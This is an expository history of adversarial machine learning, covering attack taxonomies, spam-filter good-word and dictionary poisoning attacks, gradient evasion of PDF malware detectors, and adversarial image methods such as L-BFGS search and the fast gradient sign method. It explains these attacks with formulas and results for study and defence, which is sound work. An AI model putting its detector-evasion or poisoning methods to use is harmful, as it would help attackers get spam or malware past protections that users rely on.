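# How adversarial examples in deep networks changed the classification of attacks on machine learning, 2013–2018

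## How attacks on machine learning were classified before 2013

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The field is best known for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In late 2013 researchers reported that changes too small to see could make a deep neural network misclassify an image. Over the next five years most of the field came to classify attacks by the label the attacker wanted, the size of the change, the attacker's access to the model and the attacker's knowledge of any defence. Before then, computer security researchers had classified attacks by rather different criteria, which they developed for spam filters and intrusion detectors.

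### Classifiers, gradients and datasets

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an email or an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a learning algorithm sets using correctly labelled examples. The algorithm measures error with a training loss, which is small when the output matches the label and grows as the two diverge. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) wrote the standard procedure as a minimisation in which the learner chooses, from the functions f it may consider, the one with the smallest sum of losses ℓ(f(x), y) over the training pairs of input x and label y. This works if future inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, an assumption known as stationarity, which an attacker deliberately violates.

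A deep network is a classifier made of many layers of simple functions. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to adjust each parameter so that the error falls. With the parameters held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input can be computed in the same way, and it gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker can follow this gradient to increase the error.

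Three image datasets recur in the literature after 2013. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck. ImageNet contains millions of photographs, but most attack papers use a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images.

### Three axes

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on machine learning along three axes. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic and marks each event as normal or as an intrusion. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined the definitions, with spam as the main case.

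The first axis is influence. A causative attack alters the training data and so changes the resulting classifier. An exploratory attack sends crafted inputs to the trained classifier or probes it for information. The second axis is security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier, which is a false negative, while an availability attack makes the system useless to legitimate users, usually through false positives. The third axis is specificity, which runs from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs. Although specificity is a spectrum, treating each axis as a choice of two gives eight classes of attack.

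The first two axes make four combinations, which the 2010 paper illustrated with attacks on a spam filter. Each combination has a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | The spammer sends harmless mail built from the words of a planned advertisement, and the filter learns to accept them | The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the filter learns to block normal mail |
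| **Exploratory** | The spammer rewrites an advertisement until the trained filter accepts it | The attacker sends spam under the victim's address, and bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

The last cell, which covers attacks that deny service without influencing the training data, has the least support from examples. Barreno and colleagues found few such attacks on the learning component itself, and suspected that such an attacker has easier ways to deny service.

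In 2006, an availability attack was defined as one that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable. The 2010 definition tied it mainly to false positives. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, returned to including both kinds of error and added a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the learner's responses to extract confidential information about its users or training data. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) still introduced the subject with the original three axes in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*.

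The terms "poisoning" and "evasion" gradually replaced "causative" and "exploratory" on the first axis. A poisoning attack changes the training data, while an evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model. "Poisoning" appears in the title of a 2012 paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) treat causative and exploratory attacks as what most people call poisoning and evasion. "Exploratory" is slightly broader than "evasion", because it also covers probing a classifier to learn about its training data.

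### Two attacks on spam filters

In the first attack, a spammer adds innocent words to an advertisement. Lowd and Meek (2005) tried this in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* on two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters assign a weight to every word, add up the weights of the words in a message and block the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Words more typical of legitimate mail mostly have negative weights, so the spammer can bring the sum below the threshold by adding enough words with negative weights, without removing anything.

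The number of words a spammer must add to get past a filter depends on what the spammer can find out. Random dictionary words backfired because much of the spam at the time already contained them. With words chosen only because they were common in English, it took roughly 850 to 2,100 to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that were common in English but rare in spam achieved the same result with far fewer. With the best source text, 112 were enough against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter.

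A spammer who could send test messages needed to add only 30 words. The spammer starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is just barely classified as spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that makes the filter accept the message is a good word. A refinement of this method finds the good words with the largest weights.

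On the three axes, the good word attack is exploratory, violates integrity, and can be either targeted or indiscriminate. It is targeted if the spammer has a particular advertisement to deliver, and indiscriminate if any advertisement that gets through will do. Barreno and colleagues therefore listed it under both.

The second attack goes after the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that users had downloaded more than 700,000 times. It computes a raw score for each word w from counts in the training mail:

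score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A word scores 1 if it appears only in spam and 0 if it appears only in legitimate mail. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, combines the most informative scores in a message, and uses the result to label the message spam, unsure or legitimate.

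The attacker sends the victim emails that each contain an entire dictionary. The victim's filter trains on them, correctly labeled as spam, and comes to treat every word in the dictionary as slightly more indicative of spam. The scores of rare words change the most, because the filter has little other evidence about them. Huang and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary email is quite likely to contain several rare words, even though any given one is unlikely to appear. Nelson and colleagues judged that 101 such emails, against a training set of 10,000, would make the filter useless to most users. In the 2010 experiments, on inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% attack mail, a word list drawn from Usenet newsgroups left only 47% of legitimate mail correctly labeled, compared with 97% without an attack. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attacker added, because the emails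 are so long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained more than six times as many words as the entire original training set.

This dictionary attack is causative, aims at availability and is indiscriminate. A targeted variant, the focused attack, fills the attack emails with words that the attacker expects in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Barreno and colleagues tested a defence that retrains the filter with and without each new message and discards any message that reduces accuracy on a set of known mail. It caught every dictionary email but only 7% to 25% of the focused ones, depending on how much of the target message the attacker had guessed. Focused emails are harder to catch because they are designed to affect a single future email and hardly change accuracy on the known mail.

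### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

A designer needs to know more than an attack's class to simulate it. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposed a model of the attacker for that purpose. The paper came out a few months after the first results on adversarial images, but its model formalises the practice of the preceding decade.

The attacker's goal is an objective to maximise, based on the security violation and specificity axes of the older taxonomy. The attacker's knowledge covers the training data, the features, the kind of algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the classifier. The attacker's capability covers the taxonomy's influence axis, the share of the data the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and by how much. The strategy is the attack that best achieves the goal given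 that knowledge and capability.

For spam, Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole filter and can insert or misspell at most n_max words in each message. In their model, x_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the filter accepts a message when Σ w_i x_i + w_0 is negative. The attacker makes this sum as small as possible by going through the words from the largest absolute weight down, inserting absent words with negative weights and misspelling present words with positive weights, up to the n_max limit. The researchers tested this attack on eight filters that performed similarly on ordinary test mail. All the test spam got through once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words per message, depending on the filter. Sorting the weights is enough for a linear filter, but attacking more complicated classifiers takes something like the input gradient,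 and security researchers published evasion attacks of that kind in 2013.

An attacker's capability can be limited in ways other than a limit on words. Huang and colleagues distinguished an attacker who inserts a few data points of any kind, as the dictionary attacker does, from one who can alter many points, but each only to a limited degree. In their example of the second kind, the attacker adds traffic to a network while an anomaly detector is training, so that the detector misses a later flood. Increasing traffic by an average of 10% raised the share of floods that went undetected from under 4% to 28%.

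Security researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about what an attacker knows. They borrowed Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's safety should not rest on secrets it cannot realistically keep, and generally assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Biggio and Roli use the now-common names for degrees of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, and trains a stand-in model on similar data. A black-box attacker has no exact knowledge of any component and relies on the answers to queries, but Biggio and Roli argue that even this attacker knows what task the classifier performs and which sorts of change could affect it. The deep-network literature mostly uses only "white-box" and "black-box", and uses them more loosely. An attack is white-box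 if it uses the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box if it does not need the parameters.

### Why the attacker had motives and costs

These schemes start from the attacker's goal. A spammer, for example, wants people to see an advertisement, and can achieve this either by getting past the filter or by making it block legitimate mail, so that its owner switches it off. Barreno and colleagues defined a threat model as a profile of attackers that describes their motivation and capabilities, and they described the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, the attacker chooses how to generate the data, and each outcome has a cost for both sides. The axes of the classification describe which errors and inputs account for the defender's costs. In an integrity attack the costs come from false negatives, and in a targeted attack they are concentrated on a few inputs.

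Evasion also reduces the value of an attack to the attacker. For example, a spam advertisement that is disguised too thoroughly sells nothing. Models from 2004 onwards therefore penalized each change, and Lowd and Meek, in a companion paper, asked how many queries an attacker needs to find the lowest-penalty message that passes. Huang and colleagues extended the question to penalties that grow with the distance between the altered input and the one the attacker would have liked to send. This distance represented the value the attacker lost, regardless of whether a person could see the change.

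The altered input also had to keep working. An exploit must still run, so researchers disguised attacks on two Unix programs by finding other sequences of system calls that achieved the same end. Biggio and colleagues could simulate their spam attack using only lists of words because anyone can insert or misspell a word in an email. Malicious code is harder to change without breaking it, and Biggio and Roli describe the usual solution, which is to add instructions that never execute. Huang and colleagues thought there was a serious gap between theory and practice, since a real attacker has to build an actual email or program, and some combinations of features correspond to no real object.

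These schemes suited detectors, which have a harmful class and a harmless one. Barreno and colleagues analyzed only two classes and left the extension to more classes for later, saying it was not straightforward. With two classes, the attacker's motive already determines which wrong answer they want, so "targeted" could refer only to particular messages or victims. The term later came to mean that the attacker aims for a chosen label. An image classifier with a thousand classes has no harmful class, so labeling a cat as a truck is neither a false negative nor a false positive in the sense these schemes used.

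## The discovery of adversarial examples in image classifiers, 2013–2014

The image research that later changed how attacks were classified began outside security research. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked what the units inside deep networks represent and whether a small change to an input can alter the label the network assigns.

A unit is one of the simple functions that make up a layer, and its output is its activation. Researchers had been interpreting each unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly and looking for what the images had in common, such as a diagonal stroke in handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units and found that those images had just as much in common. They concluded that the meaning probably lies in a layer's activations as a whole rather than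 in single units.

The second question was whether a network that classifies an image correctly will give the same label to a nearly identical image, as most people in computer vision assumed. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network switch labels. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to see changes to the background or to the object's shape, which would have revealed what the network was relying on. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images "adversarial examples", but their paper describes no attacker with a motive and no system to protect. They proposed using the images as extra training data.

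### Searching for the smallest change

Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to an image x, whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For a chosen wrong label l, the problem is to find the perturbation r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition ensures that the result is still a valid image. This is hard to solve exactly. The label also changes abruptly, so the first condition gives no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced that condition with a penalty:

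minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The second term pulls the image towards the wrong label, while the first keeps the change small. The number c sets the balance between them. The search then goes as follows:

1. Pick a value of c.
2. Minimise the expression with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. "Box-constrained" means that it keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.
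3. Check whether the network now labels x + r as l.
4. Adjust c and repeat, to find the smallest change that still produces l.

The paper describes step 4 as a search for the smallest c that works. This looks like a slip, because c multiplies the perturbation's size in the quantity being minimized, so a larger c gives a smaller perturbation. The method would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate local minima. A deep network's loss is not convex, so a smaller perturbation than the one found may exist.

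### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel. On MNIST, they reduced the accuracy of six classifiers to zero. The average distortion required ranged from 0.058, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, to 0.14, for a linear classifier restricted so heavily during training that it misread 20% of ordinary test digits. For AlexNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. AlexNet classified every altered photograph in the paper's illustration as an ostrich.

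Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, five times the adversarial distortion, made the 100-unit network misclassify only 5% of the digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Some of the adversarial examples also fooled separately trained networks, so the directions were not specific to one network.

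Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets" of the input space. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. This would explain how a network could do well on test images but have an adversarial example close to nearly every one. They offered this explanation only as a possibility and said they did not know how often such examples occur.

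"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. Multiplying all eight gives a limit of roughly 800,000 for the whole network, excluding the layers that rescale activations. A small limit would have ruled out adversarial examples, but this one is too large to show whether they exist.

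### Gradient attacks on malware detectors

Security researchers reached a similar method the same year by a different route. Researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would be harder to evade. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) seemed to confirm this hope. Its detector judged a PDF file by its internal structure, such as whether it contained an instruction to run a script on opening. Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker could add harmless structure to a malicious file but could not remove anything without breaking it.

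Šrndić and Laskov compared two kinds of support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the training examples. A linear SVM adds up weighted features, as the spam filters did. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores a file by its similarity to stored training files, so its boundary can curve. To attack each classifier, they took the file it classified as harmless with the most confidence and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The linear SVM's accuracy fell to about 50%. The RBF SVM missed 28 of the malicious files before the attack and 30 after it. Šrndić and Laskov called the RBF SVM "almost immune" and supposed that its nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert, but admitted they had no rigorous explanation.

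The problem was that Šrndić and Laskov's attack did not account for how an RBF kernel combines features. Copied features help an attacker against a linear classifier because each one adds its own weight to the total, whatever else is in the file. With an RBF kernel, the effect of each feature depends on all the others. Biggio and Roli later wrote that a system's resistance to an attack that was not designed for it does not show how it would fare against one that was. An attacker also does not have to invert the transformation, because the gradient gives the direction in which the score falls fastest.

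Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this into a general attack. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the file has changed and d_max is the most the attacker can change. The algorithm takes a small step against the gradient of g, moves back to the edge of the permitted region if it has left it, and repeats until the score stops falling. For the RBF SVM, the gradient is a short formula:

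∇g(x) = −2γ Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)(x − x_i)

Here x_i are the training files, y_i is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a legitimate one, α_i is a learned weight, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A step against this gradient moves the file away from nearby malicious files and towards nearby legitimate ones.

The experiments used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, described by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. The attacker could only add keywords. With 5 to 10 additions, almost every malicious file evaded the linear SVM. The RBF SVM resisted somewhat better, but it also missed more files as the attacker added more keywords. Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score is almost flat far from the boundary, which leaves the gradient close to zero and stalls the attacker's search. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that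 rewarded similarity to known legitimate files, which gave the search a direction to follow and made evasion much more successful.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits these results as the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors can be evaded. The experiments did not directly test Šrndić and Laskov's detector, which used different features, but the two later used the gradient attack themselves to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

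The 2013 paper also includes an image example, in which a handwritten 3 is altered until the classifier labels it a 7. The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels, about six per pixel on average. Biggio and Roli later described this as the first adversarial example on MNIST against a nonlinear learner, but the target in the original paper was a linear SVM, as it is in the version distributed with the attack library *AdversariaLib* (2016). The paper's evidence on nonlinear classifiers comes from its PDF experiments. The images were only an illustration, and the change did not have to be invisible. Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident mistake within a limit on how much the attacker could change the input, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that caused any mistake.

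### The linear explanation

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are too irregular. It rejected the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets of the input space.

If a single unit computes a weighted sum w·x of its n input pixels, adding a perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. When no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by ε, that is, η = ε·sign(w). If the average absolute weight is m, the sum rises by εmn.

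For an MNIST image, n is 784. Take an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and a change of 0.25 per pixel:

784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8

If the unit's output is the score of a two-class classifier, a shift of 9.8 turns 99% confidence in the right answer into more than 99% confidence in the wrong one. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel. When every weight has magnitude 0.05, the typical shift is then √784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.35, which is 28 times smaller and explains why noise had so little effect in the earlier experiments.

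The same arithmetic may explain why larger images need smaller changes. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If the weights have the same average size, changing each value by only 0.0013, a third of one brightness step, is enough to produce a shift of 9.8.

Designers make deep networks nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. The common rectified linear unit, for instance, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. Szegedy and colleagues' measurements support this. The least restricted linear classifier needed a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the deeper networks.

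### The fast gradient sign method

The linear view led directly to a much cheaper attack. Let J(θ, x, y) be the training loss for parameters θ, image x and correct label y. For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the second as large as possible. It is a sum with one term per pixel, and if each pixel may change by at most ε, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

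η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation per image, while L-BFGS needs many. In its basic form, it has no target label and pushes the image away from the correct label. It gives the worst possible perturbation of size ε for a two-class linear classifier, and an approximation of it for a deep network.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method caused a softmax classifier with no hidden layers to misclassify 99.9% of the images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. A change of 0.25 is visible and is about four times the distortion that L-BFGS needed. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still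 read the digits easily.

They also used the method to test rival explanations. The wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε as they moved further along the same direction, which was evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks got 91.1% of the examples wrong when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. This was evidence against the idea that the errors come from each network's own quirks, which would average out across several networks.

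A shallow RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. This low confidence fits the linear explanation, though the network was not much use as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues tried similar but deeper networks and found that any version nonlinear enough to resist the attack was hard to train.

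### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for one trained with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training. But generating the examples with L-BFGS was too slow for larger experiments.

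With the fast method, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples at every training step, aimed at the network as it then stood. They minimised the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on its adversarial version:

½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The maxout network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.78%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size still left adversarial error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

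The 17.9% error rate was measured against the same one-step attack used to train the network. Attacks that take many smaller steps generally succeed more often, so they would probably cause a higher error rate. When the network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

### Later explanations

The linear account explained many observations with few assumptions, but it remained in dispute. Its arithmetic holds the size of the weights fixed as images grow, but the ordinary activation w·x can then grow too, so the perturbation's effect need not increase relative to it. Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity was not enough to explain adversarial examples.

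In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made the most influential later proposal, that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that do help predict the label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a useful feature as one that correlates with a class. The feature is robust if the correlation holds after a small adversarial change, and non-robust if such a change can make it indicate a different class. People usually cannot recognise non-robust features, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

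The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered a picture of, say, a dog until a network labelled it a cat, and then recorded "cat" as its correct label. They trained a new network entirely on such pictures, which look mislabelled to a person. The new network still classified unaltered test images well above chance, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got the same result.

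They also found that the feature account does not explain every adversarial example. Some depend on flaws in one particular trained network and have little effect on others trained the same way from different random starting points. These were more common when the permitted change was small. Crawford and colleagues built a set of such examples and applied random crops, flips and small rotations. About 86% were then classified with their original label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. They think the two types are probably ends of a spectrum. *Natural Jammers* (2026) extends the feature account with evidence that non-robust features can mislead standard networks even on unaltered photographs.

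*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a cause closer to the original linear argument. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features, and the small effects add up in the one that matters. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image network is weaker, since Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition there only indirectly and could not vary it.

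Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, that set had about 3,060 dimensions by one measure, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, although this correlation does not establish cause and effect.

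*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) varied image resolution. In one set of results, the average squared change per pixel needed to alter the label fell about fifteenfold as resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the ultimate cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or something specific to deep networks.

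## Classifying attacks by goal

The early attacks on image classifiers had different goals. Szegedy and colleagues searched for a change that produced one chosen wrong label. The fast gradient sign method pushed an image away from its correct label, and any wrong label counted as success. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) organized attacks on deep networks into a taxonomy with two axes, the attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge of the network.

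### Four goals

Papernot and colleagues considered only attacks on the "integrity" of a trained network's output, a word they used more broadly than Barreno and colleagues had. In the older scheme, an integrity attack gets something harmful past a detector. In the newer one, it is any attack that makes the output wrong or less certain. Papernot and colleagues listed four goals, which Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, later illustrated with traffic signs:

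- Confidence reduction makes the network less sure of its answer. It still recognises a stop sign, but with a lower probability.
- Misclassification changes the label to any wrong one. The network takes the stop sign for some other sign, and the attacker does not mind which.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input that the network assigns to a class of the attacker's choice. Papernot and colleagues' example is a pattern of speckles that the network reads as a digit.
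- Source/target misclassification gives a chosen wrong label to a specific input. The attacker alters a picture of a stop sign until the network labels it a "go" sign.

The last two goals differ in where the attacker starts. The attacker can make up the speckles from scratch, whereas the other goal requires starting with a particular image from another class, such as the stop sign. Chakraborty and colleagues made this difference less clear. Their example of targeted misclassification is a classifier that labels any image as a "go" sign, which is much harder than making up a single pattern of speckles.

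Papernot and colleagues tested source/target misclassification in their main experiments. They took 10,000 MNIST test digits and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the other nine digits by brightening pixels, two at a time, up to 14.5% of the image. About 97% of the 90,000 attempts succeeded.

### From four goals to two

Most later papers divided attacks only into untargeted ones, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label, and targeted ones, which succeed only if it outputs the label the attacker chose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treated "source-target misclassification" and "targeted attack" as synonyms. So the modern targeted attack corresponds to Papernot and colleagues' fourth goal, not to the one they called targeted. Confidence reduction was no longer a category, because an attack now counted as a success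 only if the label changed.

The two remaining goals lead to slightly different optimisation problems. Let C(x) be the label that the network gives to an image x, C*(x) the correct label, t the attacker's chosen label and δ the perturbation. The targeted problem is the one that Szegedy and colleagues had tried to solve:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t

The untargeted problem changes only the condition:

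minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C*(x)

The basic fast gradient sign method is untargeted. Its targeted version lowers the training loss J for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, used one formula for both goals when they attacked the object recognition system of a humanoid robot. Let f_k(x) be the classifier's score for class k. The formula compares this score with the highest score among the other classes:

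Ω(x) = f_k(x) − max_{l≠k} f_l(x)

In an untargeted attack, k is the correct class and the attacker minimizes Ω, while in a targeted attack, k is the attacker's chosen class and the attacker maximizes Ω. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a stop sign a score of 5 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 1 for "go". An untargeted attacker starts with Ω = 5 − 4 = 1 and succeeds once Ω falls below zero, probably when "yield" overtakes "stop". An attacker who wants "go" starts with Ω = 1 − 5 = −4 and has to raise it above zero, which is a much larger change.

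### The easiest, average and hardest label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, left untargeted attacks out of their study because they considered them "strictly less powerful". Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but the reverse does not hold. An attacker with a good targeted attack can run it once for each wrong label and keep the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner regarded an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for that search. If d_t(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x the label t, the smallest untargeted perturbation has size

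d(x) = min_{t ≠ C*(x)} d_t(x)

Untargeted attacks are "less powerful" in terms of what the attacker can achieve. But they are harder to defend against, because a model that resists all untargeted attacks of a given size also resists every targeted attack of that size.

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for three ways of choosing it. For the average case, they picked a wrong label at random. They also attacked every wrong label and reported the easiest as the attacker's best case and the hardest as the worst case.

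Suppose a ten-class network correctly recognises a handwritten 3. The smallest perturbation that turns it into a 5 has length 1.2. The lengths for the other digits are 1.4 for a 2 or an 8, 1.6 for a 9, 1.7 for a 7, 2.0 for a 0, 2.1 for a 6, 2.2 for a 4 and 2.6 for a 1. The best case is 1.2, the worst case is 2.6 and the average case is 1.8. If the attacker may use a perturbation of length 1.5 at most, the success rate depends on how the researcher chooses the target label. It is 100% in the best case, 0% in the worst case and 33% for a randomly chosen target, because three of the nine digits are within reach.

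Carlini and Wagner's measurements show similar differences. Their own attack, which minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation, always succeeded, so the table gives the average length it needed. For the fast gradient sign method, the table gives the success rate.

| | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
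| Fast gradient sign, MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign, ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

The fast gradient sign method moves in a straight line from the image. Carlini and Wagner let it take a step of any size, but for the hardest labels that line never reached the target class. Goodfellow and colleagues' 89.4% error rate for this method came from untargeted attacks, so it gives little indication of how often an attacker could have obtained a particular label.

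The choice of target matters more when there are more classes. On MNIST, the hardest label needed a perturbation about twice as long as the easiest. On ImageNet, the ratio was about seven, although Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random targets per image to save time and probably missed some of the extremes. When they minimised the number of changed pixels instead, the easiest ImageNet label required changing 48 pixels on average and the hardest 5,200.

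Papernot and colleagues had looked for patterns in this variation across the 90 pairs of digits. The hardest digits for their attack to produce were 1s and 7s, while 0s, 8s and 9s were easy. Images of 1s, 7s and 9s were easy to start from, and images of 0s, 2s and 8s were hard. This may be partly because the attack could only brighten pixels, and it is easier to add bright pixels to a thin digit than to disguise a digit that already has many.

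The claim that untargeted attacks are weaker assumes that the attacker can find the smallest perturbation for every label, but real attacks only approximate it. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that an untargeted attack is easier in theory, but that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better in practice. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, and the two searches can get stuck at different points. Carlini and colleagues recommended testing defences with both kinds of attack and stating which kind each result is for.

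### Two meanings of "targeted"

The newer use of "targeted" conflicted with that of Barreno and colleagues, who had applied the word to attacks on particular inputs or users. An attack that alters a whole test set of photographs so that a network labels all of them "ostrich" is targeted in the newer sense but indiscriminate in the older one.

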